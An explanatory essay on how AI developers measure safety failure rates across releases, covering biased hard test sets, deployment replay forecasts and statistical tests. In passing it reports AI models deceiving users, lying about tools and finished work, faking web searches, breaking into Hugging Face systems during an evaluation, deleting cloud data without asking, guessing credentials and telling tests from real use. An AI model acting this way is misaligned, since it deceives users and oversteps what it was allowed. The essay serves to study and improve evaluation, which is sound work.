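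OpenAI had seen pronounced deception from earlier reasoning models in coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome and in tasks with broken tools. In tests of those two situations, GPT-5 deceived users much less often than its predecessor o3 (17% against 47%, and 11% against 61%). It improved less on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, where the rate of correct abstention rose from 44% to 53%. Choosing situations in which earlier models had failed may have contributed to the difference, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on both kinds of task, and AbstentionBench measures a different behavior.

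Because such a test set is usually biased in favor of the newer model, a worse result on it is harder to dismiss than a better one. On Production Benchmarks in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the average failure rate, with each category weighted equally, is 8.9% for both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2, 9.9% for GPT-5.3 and 14.3% for GPT-5.5. Any cases OpenAI added because GPT-5.3 failed on them would have made GPT-5.3 look worse, so they cannot explain why GPT-5.5 did worse still. Only the increases for gore (from 13.3% to 29.7%) and sexual content (from 14.3% to 19.4%) were statistically significant.

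### Refreshing the test after every release

The bias can recur at each release if the developer keeps replacing the test with the newest model's failures. Suppose that three successive models each fail on 3.9% of all prompts and have unrelated weak points. The table gives their failure rates in fresh runs:

| | Edition 1 (Model 1's failures) | Edition 2 (Model 2's failures) | Edition 3 (Model 3's failures) |
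|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 23.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Model 2 | 3.9% | 23.3% | 3.9% |
| Model 3 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

Model 2's failure rate on edition 1 is a sixth of Model 1's. The developer then builds edition 2 from Model 2's failures, and Model 2's rate goes back up to 23.3%. Model 3's rate on edition 2 is again a sixth of Model 2's, and the pattern repeats with each new model and edition. Chaining the comparisons by multiplying their ratios would put Model 3 at 0.65% on edition 1's scale and a fourth model at 0.11%, although safety never improved.

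Backfilling by running Model 1 on edition 2 does not solve the problem, because Model 1 scores 3.9% and Model 2 then looks six times worse than its predecessor. Comparing models only within one system card, as OpenAI advises, does not remove the bias either, since the predecessor in the card may be the model whose failures supplied the items. Models 1 and 2 score the same only on edition 3, which the developer built from another model's failures.

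ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, was built in a similar way. Its builders asked people to write items that would fool a particular model, BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. When Phang and colleagues ran a range of models on the later rounds, most scored at about chance and RoBERTa-Large scored well below it.

### What hard sets are good for

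A random sample would avoid all this, but it takes many more prompts to study rare failures that way. In the example, the old model would fail on about 15 of 390 random prompts, compared with 91 of the selected ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, a developer would need about 1,170 random prompts per model but only about 160 selected ones.

Some failures are very rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would contain about one violation.

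Known failures can also help find new ones. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-response results to predict which prompts with no failure so far would produce one in the 150-response run. The top-ranked tenth of these prompts contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well.

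A set of past failures is also the right test of whether a new model repeats them. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking problems with a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra does not repeat that failure, but as OpenAI acknowledges, it is only weak evidence about other tasks.

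### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to select items with one set of responses and measure with another, as Reynolds suggests for finding a model's worst items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how results on single items change when users switch models, used this approach to choose its benchmarks. The researchers ran three models ten times on 30 items from each of 11 benchmarks, used the results to choose three, and left the screening data out of the main analysis.

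A developer can also keep only the prompts on which the old model fails twice. In the example, that leaves 91 prompts, and the old model fails on 30% of them in a third run. It fails more reliably on these prompts, but the set is much smaller, and the unrelated successor now looks nearly eight times better instead of six. Separating the runs corrects for luck but not for differences in the models' weak points.

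A developer can draw test items from the failures of models outside the comparison, rather than from the old model's failures. If the old model and its successor each share half of their hard prompts with a third model, both fail on 12.5% of that model's failures. The comparison is then fair, and the failure rate is still three times that of a random sample. This makes the test harder only to the extent that models share weaknesses, because prompts that an unrelated model failed on are no harder than random ones. The third model should also be about equally similar to the two being compared. An older release from the same company may resemble the old model more than its successor.

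Pooling failures from several models reduces the bias but does not remove it. If the old model supplies a quarter of the items and three unrelated models supply the rest, the old model fails on 8.8% of the test and its successor on 3.9%. Running more models costs more, and a company's own traffic contains only its own models' failures. Pooling also does not correct the excess of items on which human annotators disagree about the right answer, another fault that Phang and colleagues found in filtered sets.

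When test items are chosen using several models' results, developers can check for bias by testing models that had no part in the selection. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused. Refusing was the correct response, so any bias would favor those families. The researchers therefore compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside them.

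Another option is to search for failures in every model with equal effort. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, automated attackers probe each model and adapt to its answers, so the attacks target that model's own weaknesses. In the invented example, giving both models all 10,000 prompts would reveal 390 failures in each, correctly showing that neither is safer. This approach requires a full search for every model, and when the attacks adapt, the models no longer face identical items.

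A developer can get an estimate that selection has not distorted by testing on a random sample as well as the hard set. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, reports results on uniformly sampled conversations as well as on Production Benchmarks. But the random sample has to be large. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 3.9%, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect a modest improvement.

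If the developer records each item's selection probability, one test can include all the known failures and still estimate the overall failure rate. The developer could keep all 390 prompts that the old model failed and a random tenth of the 9,610 that it passed, then give each of the passed prompts ten times the weight when calculating the rate. If the developer also reruns the old model, both models get the correct rate of 3.9%. The test has 1,351 items and estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a random sample of that size.

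In existing test sets, labeling each item with the model whose failure brought it in lets a reader compare two models on the items that came from neither of them. It also helps to record the original mistake. On conversations that users flagged, OpenAI reports both how often a model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. A new model that avoids the old mistakes but makes new ones would improve only on the second measure.

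## Measuring failure rates in live use

A random sample of live traffic avoids the bias of items chosen because of past failures, but the developer no longer controls the mix of requests. Requests change over time, whichever model is answering. People also try things with a new model that its predecessor could not do.

Suppose that Model A from the earlier examples is in service until June and Model B replaces it in July. A fails on 2% of ordinary requests and 20% of hard ones, and B on 1% and 15%:

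| | Model in service | Hard requests | Live failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 20% | 5.6% |
| June | A | 25% | 6.5% |
| July | B | 40% | 6.6% |

The live failure rate rose by 0.9 points between January and June although the model stayed the same. It rose by only 0.1 points between June and July because two larger changes nearly canceled out. B would have failed on 4.5% of June's requests, 2.0 points less than A, but the harder tasks that B attracted added 2.1 points. A developer can measure gradual drift in requests by watching one model for several months. But new uses arrive together with a new model, so comparing live rates before and after a release can't separate their effects.

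The conditions in which models are used also change. In Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, Claude Fable 5.1 seemed slightly more likely than its predecessor to distort users' wishes when it passed work to subagents (other AI agents working under it). Anthropic had also changed its safeguards and its instructions for subagents, and notes that these changes may explain the difference.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

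OpenAI has a method for holding live requests fixed, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model in service, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
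4. Grade every response in each category, and use the failure rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

$r(X \to Y)$ is the failure rate when model $X$ answers conversations from $Y$'s traffic, and $r(X)$ is $X$'s failure rate in live use. If $X$ is the new model and $Y$ the old one, comparing $r(X \to Y)$ with $r(Y \to Y)$ gives the change in behavior on the old model's mix of conversations. The new model writes only one response in each conversation, and the earlier responses come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, generating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

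The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments, all of the Thinking versions:

| Model | Dates of the traffic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | about 700,000 |

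GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses in 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, and nine concern misalignment, such as lying about tools. The rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample leaves out enterprise customers, developers using the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Replayed conversations also look real to a model. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test therefore has much less chance to do so in a replay.

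### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 by filing their forecasts and methods on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

| Hypothesis | Result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| The replay forecasts better than assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66) |
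| The replay forecasts better than OpenAI's hard test set built from past failures | Better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but not a confirmatory result |
| No new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 3 of 100,000 responses | Consistent: a search of live conversations found none |

The hard test set is OpenAI's published Production Benchmarks. To forecast live rates from its results, the team fitted a line in each category through the results of three earlier models, on logarithmic scales. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in these forecasts. Correcting it made the test set a stronger baseline and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, the only ones made before release. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmatory.

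The comparison with GPT-5.2's rates also needed a correction because someone had copied the rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. The error favored the replay, but even with it the replay did not do significantly better (p = 0.20).

The scoring rule for these tests rewards forecasts that make the observed number of failures more probable. Getting a common behavior wrong costs far more than getting a rare one wrong by the same factor, so three categories largely decided the result. Rates are per 100,000 responses:

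| | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was almost exactly right about the tripling of lies about tools, but badly wrong about fabricated facts and calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

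Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories whose live rates changed at least 1.5-fold. The replay came closer to the new live rate than GPT-5.2's old rate did in eight of these, compared with three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but selecting categories this way favors the replay, because the old rate is off by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. A developer deciding whether to release a model also doesn't know which categories will change that much.

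The search for new misbehavior has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search of replayed GPT-5.1 conversations would have found it before the release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the search would find rarer behaviors.

### Getting the direction right

A developer may only want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. The replay and the hard test set can be compared on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which makes 27 cases:

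| | Cases | Replay right | Hard test set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| – extremism | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| – all other categories | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Live rate changed less | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For large changes, the replay did much better than the test set, getting 12 of 13 right against 7 of 13. Three of the test set's six misses were in extremism, where no model failed on any of its prompts. Williams and colleagues count such ties as wrong, which is fair because a test that no model fails gives a developer no warning. Outside extremism, though, the gap shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. Over all 20 categories, including misalignment, the replay got 84% of the large changes right.

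The replay predicted the wrong direction for one of the 13 large changes, the change in sexual content. The live rate rose from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2, while the replay predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8. The failure rate on the hard test set also fell, from 6.6% to 3.9%. Both fixed-item comparisons suggest that GPT-5.2 behaved better on the same requests.

When OpenAI later needed a baseline for GPT-5.4, its replay of GPT-5.2 gave 100.3. If that run used GPT-5.2's own traffic, as the design implies, the published rates split the live change into three factors:

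$$\frac{r(5.2)}{r(5.1)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.2 \to 5.1)}{r(5.1 \to 5.1)}}_{\text{behavior}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.2 \to 5.2)}{r(5.2 \to 5.1)}}_{\text{mix}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.2)\,/\,r(5.2 \to 5.2)}{r(5.1)\,/\,r(5.1 \to 5.1)}}_{\text{replay conditions}}$$

$$1.67 = 0.67 \times 2.65 \times 0.94$$

By this calculation, GPT-5.2 produced a third less disallowed sexual content on the old requests, but the requests changed so much that the live rate still rose by two thirds. The replay may have measured the change in the model correctly and missed only the change in what users requested. OpenAI does not make this calculation, and changes to the replay software between the two runs could account for some of the 2.65.

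### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues do split their forecast errors for GPT-5.4 in a similar way:

- Comparing $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ isolates the effect of different conversation openings, because the model and the replay conditions are the same.
- Comparing $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ with the live rate $r(5.4)$ isolates the mismatch between replay and real conditions, because the openings come from the same traffic.

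The two errors multiply to give the total forecast error, so they can cancel. If different openings doubled a forecast and unrealistic conditions halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

If only the openings had differed, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The mismatch in conditions caused the larger errors, including most of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking (1.7 predicted, 35.2 observed). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generated replayed responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to handle because web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation.

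The study has 60 forecasts across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The correlation between forecast and live rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of accuracy because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that keeps them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with live rates of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's live rates.

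OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing one replay with another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with both models, so any flaw in the replay that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor cancels out. Comparing a forecast with a live rate can be misleading. For calculator hacking, comparing the forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0 would have suggested a fall of 85%, but the live rate tripled.

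The Sol comparison pointed to 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses) and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. Twenty such tests would produce up to two false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live results because it had since changed the replay software too much. Keeping the old version of the software, as one keeps a frozen test, would have allowed the check.

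### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one session, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 internal coding sessions. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model, shown a real and a replayed ending, picked the replayed one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model did not have these aids, the judge picked the replayed ending 11.6% of the time.

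OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on past coding tasks, as described earlier. It also compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, using both a replay and live monitoring. In the replay, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, so a change in what employees asked for is unlikely to be the main explanation. The replayed openings came partly from GPT-5.5's sessions and partly from those of a pre-final Sol, similar to how Kitagawa averaged the old and new mixes.

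### Changes while one model is in service

Williams and colleagues also tracked live rates each week. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments, but the reverse was true for the quarter of categories with the largest variation.

They attribute shifts in requests to new applications, world events, new tools and connections to other services, the seasons, and privacy changes that alter which conversations OpenAI may use. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in service, so each model changed slightly from week to week, and not all the weekly variation comes from users.

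Chance probably adds to the variation. GPT-5's 200,000 conversations span about 14 weeks, which is about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

Replaying the most recent traffic is the better choice for forecasting. OpenAI sampled traffic from each deployment's whole window to get broader coverage, but later concluded that the last few weeks might have been a better guide.

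### Sycophancy on a fixed set and in live use

An A/B test deals with drift directly. The developer gives the old model to one random group of users and the new model to another during the same weeks, so world events and school holidays affect both groups alike. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports early A/B results for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, next to results on a fixed set of messages:

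| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5's fast model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the fixed set | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Prevalence in live use, free users | | | −69% |
| Prevalence in live use, paid users | | | −75% |

The fixed set measures only the model's behavior, while the live figures also include any change in what people asked once they had the new model. All three results are close, so there is no sign that new uses canceled out the improvement.

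However, the figures are not on the same scale, because the fixed set consists of messages that could draw out a bad response, while the live measurement uses a random sample of responses. OpenAI calls the live results preliminary and gives no margins of error. Free and paid users may also make different requests, which would be enough for the same model change to produce different improvements in the two groups.

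OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as part of its reward. If a similar grader produced all the figures in the table, some of the fall could come from the model learning to write responses that the grader scores favorably. Live traffic would not reveal this, because the grader would score such responses just as favorably there.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the organizers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic.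 Predictions from WildChat of which model in a pair would have the lower live rate in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle whether one release improved on the last.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts were worst in six categories connected with agentic work, where current use has moved furthest from WildChat. They reported errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment as a whole, so a few extreme cases probably account for the 37-fold figure. WildChat contains little data on such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

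For tracking a trend, one advantage of an old public collection over fresh traffic is that anyone can run every model on the same conversations. However, new models may have seen those conversations in training.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated alignment tests, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, since Petri tests for high-stakes misbehavior in invented scenarios and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. They suggest that both rankings may reflect general quality, in which case neither reveals much about rare, serious failures. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Repeating the ranking with o3 as the judge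 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Changing tasks in Anthropic's training runs

Training raises the same difficulty as live traffic, because developers change the tasks from one model to the next. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It reports how often the model misbehaved during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

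One measure was how often the model mentioned a grader that did not appear in its instructions. Longer episodes contain such remarks more often, and episode lengths changed during training, so Anthropic separated agentic coding from other tasks and split each group at its median length. The rate stayed fairly constant within each of the four groups. Splitting by length removes the effect of length, but length depends partly on the model's behavior. If training had made the model work longer and therefore think about graders more, the split would have hidden some of that change.

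Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on tasks from 16 coding environments, using the same judge to grade both models. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates. The comparison is imperfect because the Mythos 5.1 transcripts came from its training, while the Opus 5 transcripts were fresh samples. Anthropic had also picked environments with high rates of grader mentions. If it picked them using Mythos 5.1's transcripts, the comparison is somewhat unfair to that model.

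Anthropic warns that results on cheating and lying "are not always directly comparable" between models, because each model trained on a different mix of environments. Where it can, it also reports rates on environments that several models share. On shared environments, Claude Opus 4.6 lied about its own work in 0.59% of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in 0.18%. Over each model's full training mix, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of tasks. Anthropic declines to compare rates of attempted cheating between models that trained on different environments, because the environments strongly affect how often models try to cheat.

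The measured rate of misuse of passwords and other credentials depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On a fixed set of older environments, every model's rate was below 0.01%, and Mythos 5.1 had no cases. Over its full training mix, which includes newer environments, its rate was 0.43%. Some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested its production models on login screens in new environments, and all of them tried to guess the credentials in every run. The 0.43% therefore probably reflects the new tasks more than a new tendency in Mythos 5.1, and the older environments gave earlier models few chances to show the same behavior.

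## Stating the uncertainty and checking a published trend

Claude Mythos 5.1 lied about its own work less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on the training environments they shared. A changed mix of tasks can't explain that gap, but chance, a biased grader or an unrepresentative choice of environments still could. The error bar on a published failure rate usually covers only some of these three.

### Where the error comes from

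| Source of error | How it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | Another equally good set of items would give a different rate | More items |
| Variation between runs | The model responds differently to the same item | More runs per item, or more items |
| Related items | Variants of one scenario tend to fail together | More distinct scenarios |
| Grader error | The grader misses failures or flags safe responses | Checking the grader against human labels |
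| Linking error | The shared items or models misstate the difference between two editions | More shared items or models, or fewer links |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. If a test has $N$ unrelated items and the model answers each $K$ times, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{N}}$$

where $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance of the failure probability from item to item and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variance of a single response on a given item. Take the earlier example in which a model has a 1% chance of failing on nine tenths of the prompts and a 30% chance on the rest. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.61 percentage points with one run per prompt and 0.32 with ten. No number of runs can bring it below 0.28, because a different 1,000 prompts would still have contained more or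 fewer of the hard ones.

Whether item sampling matters depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar items. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's items but not on all similar items. An alignment trend nearly always concerns all similar items. The main exception is a set of past incidents that a developer wants to prevent from recurring.

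Related items provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. If items come in groups of $m$, and the difference between two models has a correlation of $\rho$ within a group, the effective number of items is $N / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$. For example, 500 items made up of 50 scenarios in ten variants each, with a correlation of 0.2, provide about as much information as 179 unrelated items.

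*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as unrelated, the test was too small to detect four of the gaps reliably. Allowing for similarities between questions in the same subject raised that to six. One gap of 6.6 points seemed to need 432 questions, but the corrected requirement was 13,621 because the better model's lead came mostly from particular subjects.

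Adding test items doesn't correct grader error. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and also flags 2% of safe responses. A true fall from 4% to 3% then appears as a fall from 5.5% to 4.6%. The direction is right because the example assumes the same error rates for both models, which may not hold in practice. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge model grade the same responses under 12 wordings of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 with one wording (5.8% against 7.9%) and less safe with another (16.8% against 15.0%). Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so we can't tell from the study which wording is right.

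### How linking error grows

Independent errors add as variances. If each link in a chain of editions has a standard error of 0.5 points, then after $k$ links

$$\text{SE}_{\text{chain}} = 0.5\sqrt{k}$$

which is 1.0 after four links. An apparent improvement of 1.5 points over those four links would be within the range of chance, even if the developer had measured every model perfectly. A bias that recurs at each link grows faster. Four links that each err by 0.5 points in the same direction put the series out by 2.0. Backfill avoids both problems, because running the oldest model on the newest edition replaces the whole chain with one direct comparison.

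Links between real tests are often weaker than their users assume. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's original task suite with the enlarged one, using seven models with results on both. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Joining the suites by multiplying every old horizon by the same factor would ignore this difference, and the error would be largest for the models furthest from those used to link the suites. With seven models, the chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 reaches 80% only if the difference is at least about 25%. Costa estimates that METR would need about 31 shared models with a similar spread of scores to detect a difference of 10%.

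### Testing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the items that both pass or both fail carry no information about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. Let $c$ be the number of items that only the old model fails and $b$ the number that only the new model fails. If the models are equally likely to fail, each disagreement is a coin toss, so

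$$z = \frac{c - b}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

should lie between about −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of comparisons. With few disagreements it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

Suppose the old model alone fails 23 of 1,560 shared items, and the new model alone fails 8. Then $z$ is 2.7, and the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1% if the two models were equally likely to fail. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting an interval for the paired difference, which is more informative than "significant" alone. Here the failure rate fell by 0.96 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

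The saving over separate samples can be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_A$ to $p_B$ at the 5% level, a developer needs

$$n_{\text{separate}} = 7.85 \times \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2} \qquad n_{\text{shared}} = 7.85 \times \frac{q - (p_A - p_B)^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of items on which the models disagree, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal values for the 5% level and 80% power. For a fall from 4% to 3%, separate samples require about 5,300 items per model. The number of shared items depends on $q$:

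| Models disagree on | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of items | 1.0% | 0.0% | about 780 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,560 |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | about 3,130 |
| 6.8% (failures unrelated) | 3.9% | 2.9% | about 5,300 |

Pairing doesn't help if the two models' failures are unrelated, but models tend to fail on the same items. Across 40 comparisons of small open models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15.

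The second formula also gives the smallest change that a finished test could reliably have detected, roughly $2.8\sqrt{q/n}$. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) puts this at 8.3 points for two methods that disagreed on 35 of 200 questions. A finding of "no significant difference" from that test would therefore not rule out a sizable real difference.

McNemar's test uses one result per item. A developer with several runs can instead average each model's results on each item and test the mean difference, which reduces the noise further. Wang illustrates the effect of pairing and averaging with HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. The smallest significant difference between two typical models is about 11 points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both.

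Before a release, a developer may only want to know whether the new model is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) checks this with a one-sided version of the exact test and detects accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. It mainly compares a model with optimized copies of itself, which should disagree with the original on few items. Successive releases will usually disagree on more items, so comparing them requires larger tests.

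### Many categories at once

A system card may report tests for change in 20 categories, each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With eight categories it is 34%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This makes real changes harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11. In a safety test, overlooking a real deterioration may do more harm than investigating a false one. A developer can therefore flag categories at the ordinary 5% level and test the flagged ones again on fresh items before announcing a change. But anyone claiming an improvement should name the category in advance or apply the correction, because at least one of 20 categories will often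 appear to improve by chance.

### A checklist for published trends

A reader should make these checks in order, because if the items, the grader or the settings differ, a significance test on the totals can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test.

| Check | What a reader can still conclude if it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Did every model answer the same items? | Category rates may be comparable if the new items follow the same specification. The crude rates are not. |
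| 2. Did every item keep the same weight? | The reader can reweight the category rates to one mix. If they all moved in the same direction, so did behavior under any fixed mix. |
| 3. Were the grader and the settings the same? | Each result describes its own model under its own conditions. The difference between the models is unknown until someone regrades or reruns them. |
| 4. Did the tester run the older models again? | Models within one card are comparable. A series across cards needs a link, with its linking error. |
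| 5. Did the category definitions stay the same? | Unaffected categories are still comparable. For the others, the reader can merge both versions into the narrowest group they share, if the counts are available. |
| 6. Did the publisher give item counts and shares? | The reader can see the direction of each category's change, but can't calculate its uncertainty or an overall rate that reflects the test's mix. |
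| 7. Did the publisher explain how it selected the items? | The direction of any bias is unknown. If the items came from the old model's failures, an improvement is probably overstated, while a deterioration is harder to dismiss. |

A failure on the third check is the hardest to correct for, because a change of settings affects some models more than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct questioning with a scaffold called map-reduce. The safety rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was between 1 and 38 points lower with the scaffold, depending on the model, so no single correction would work for all of them.

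### OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 Instant

The first table in OpenAI's May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant compares the model with three predecessors on Production Benchmarks. OpenAI prints the share of safe responses. As failure rates, the last two columns are:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Marked as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 7.5% | 6.6% | −0.9 | |
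| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 7.3% | 4.3% | −3.0 | |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 5.7% | +5.7 | |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | +7.7 | |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 12.2% | +0.6 | |
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | +16.4 | yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | +5.1 | yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | +3.5 | |

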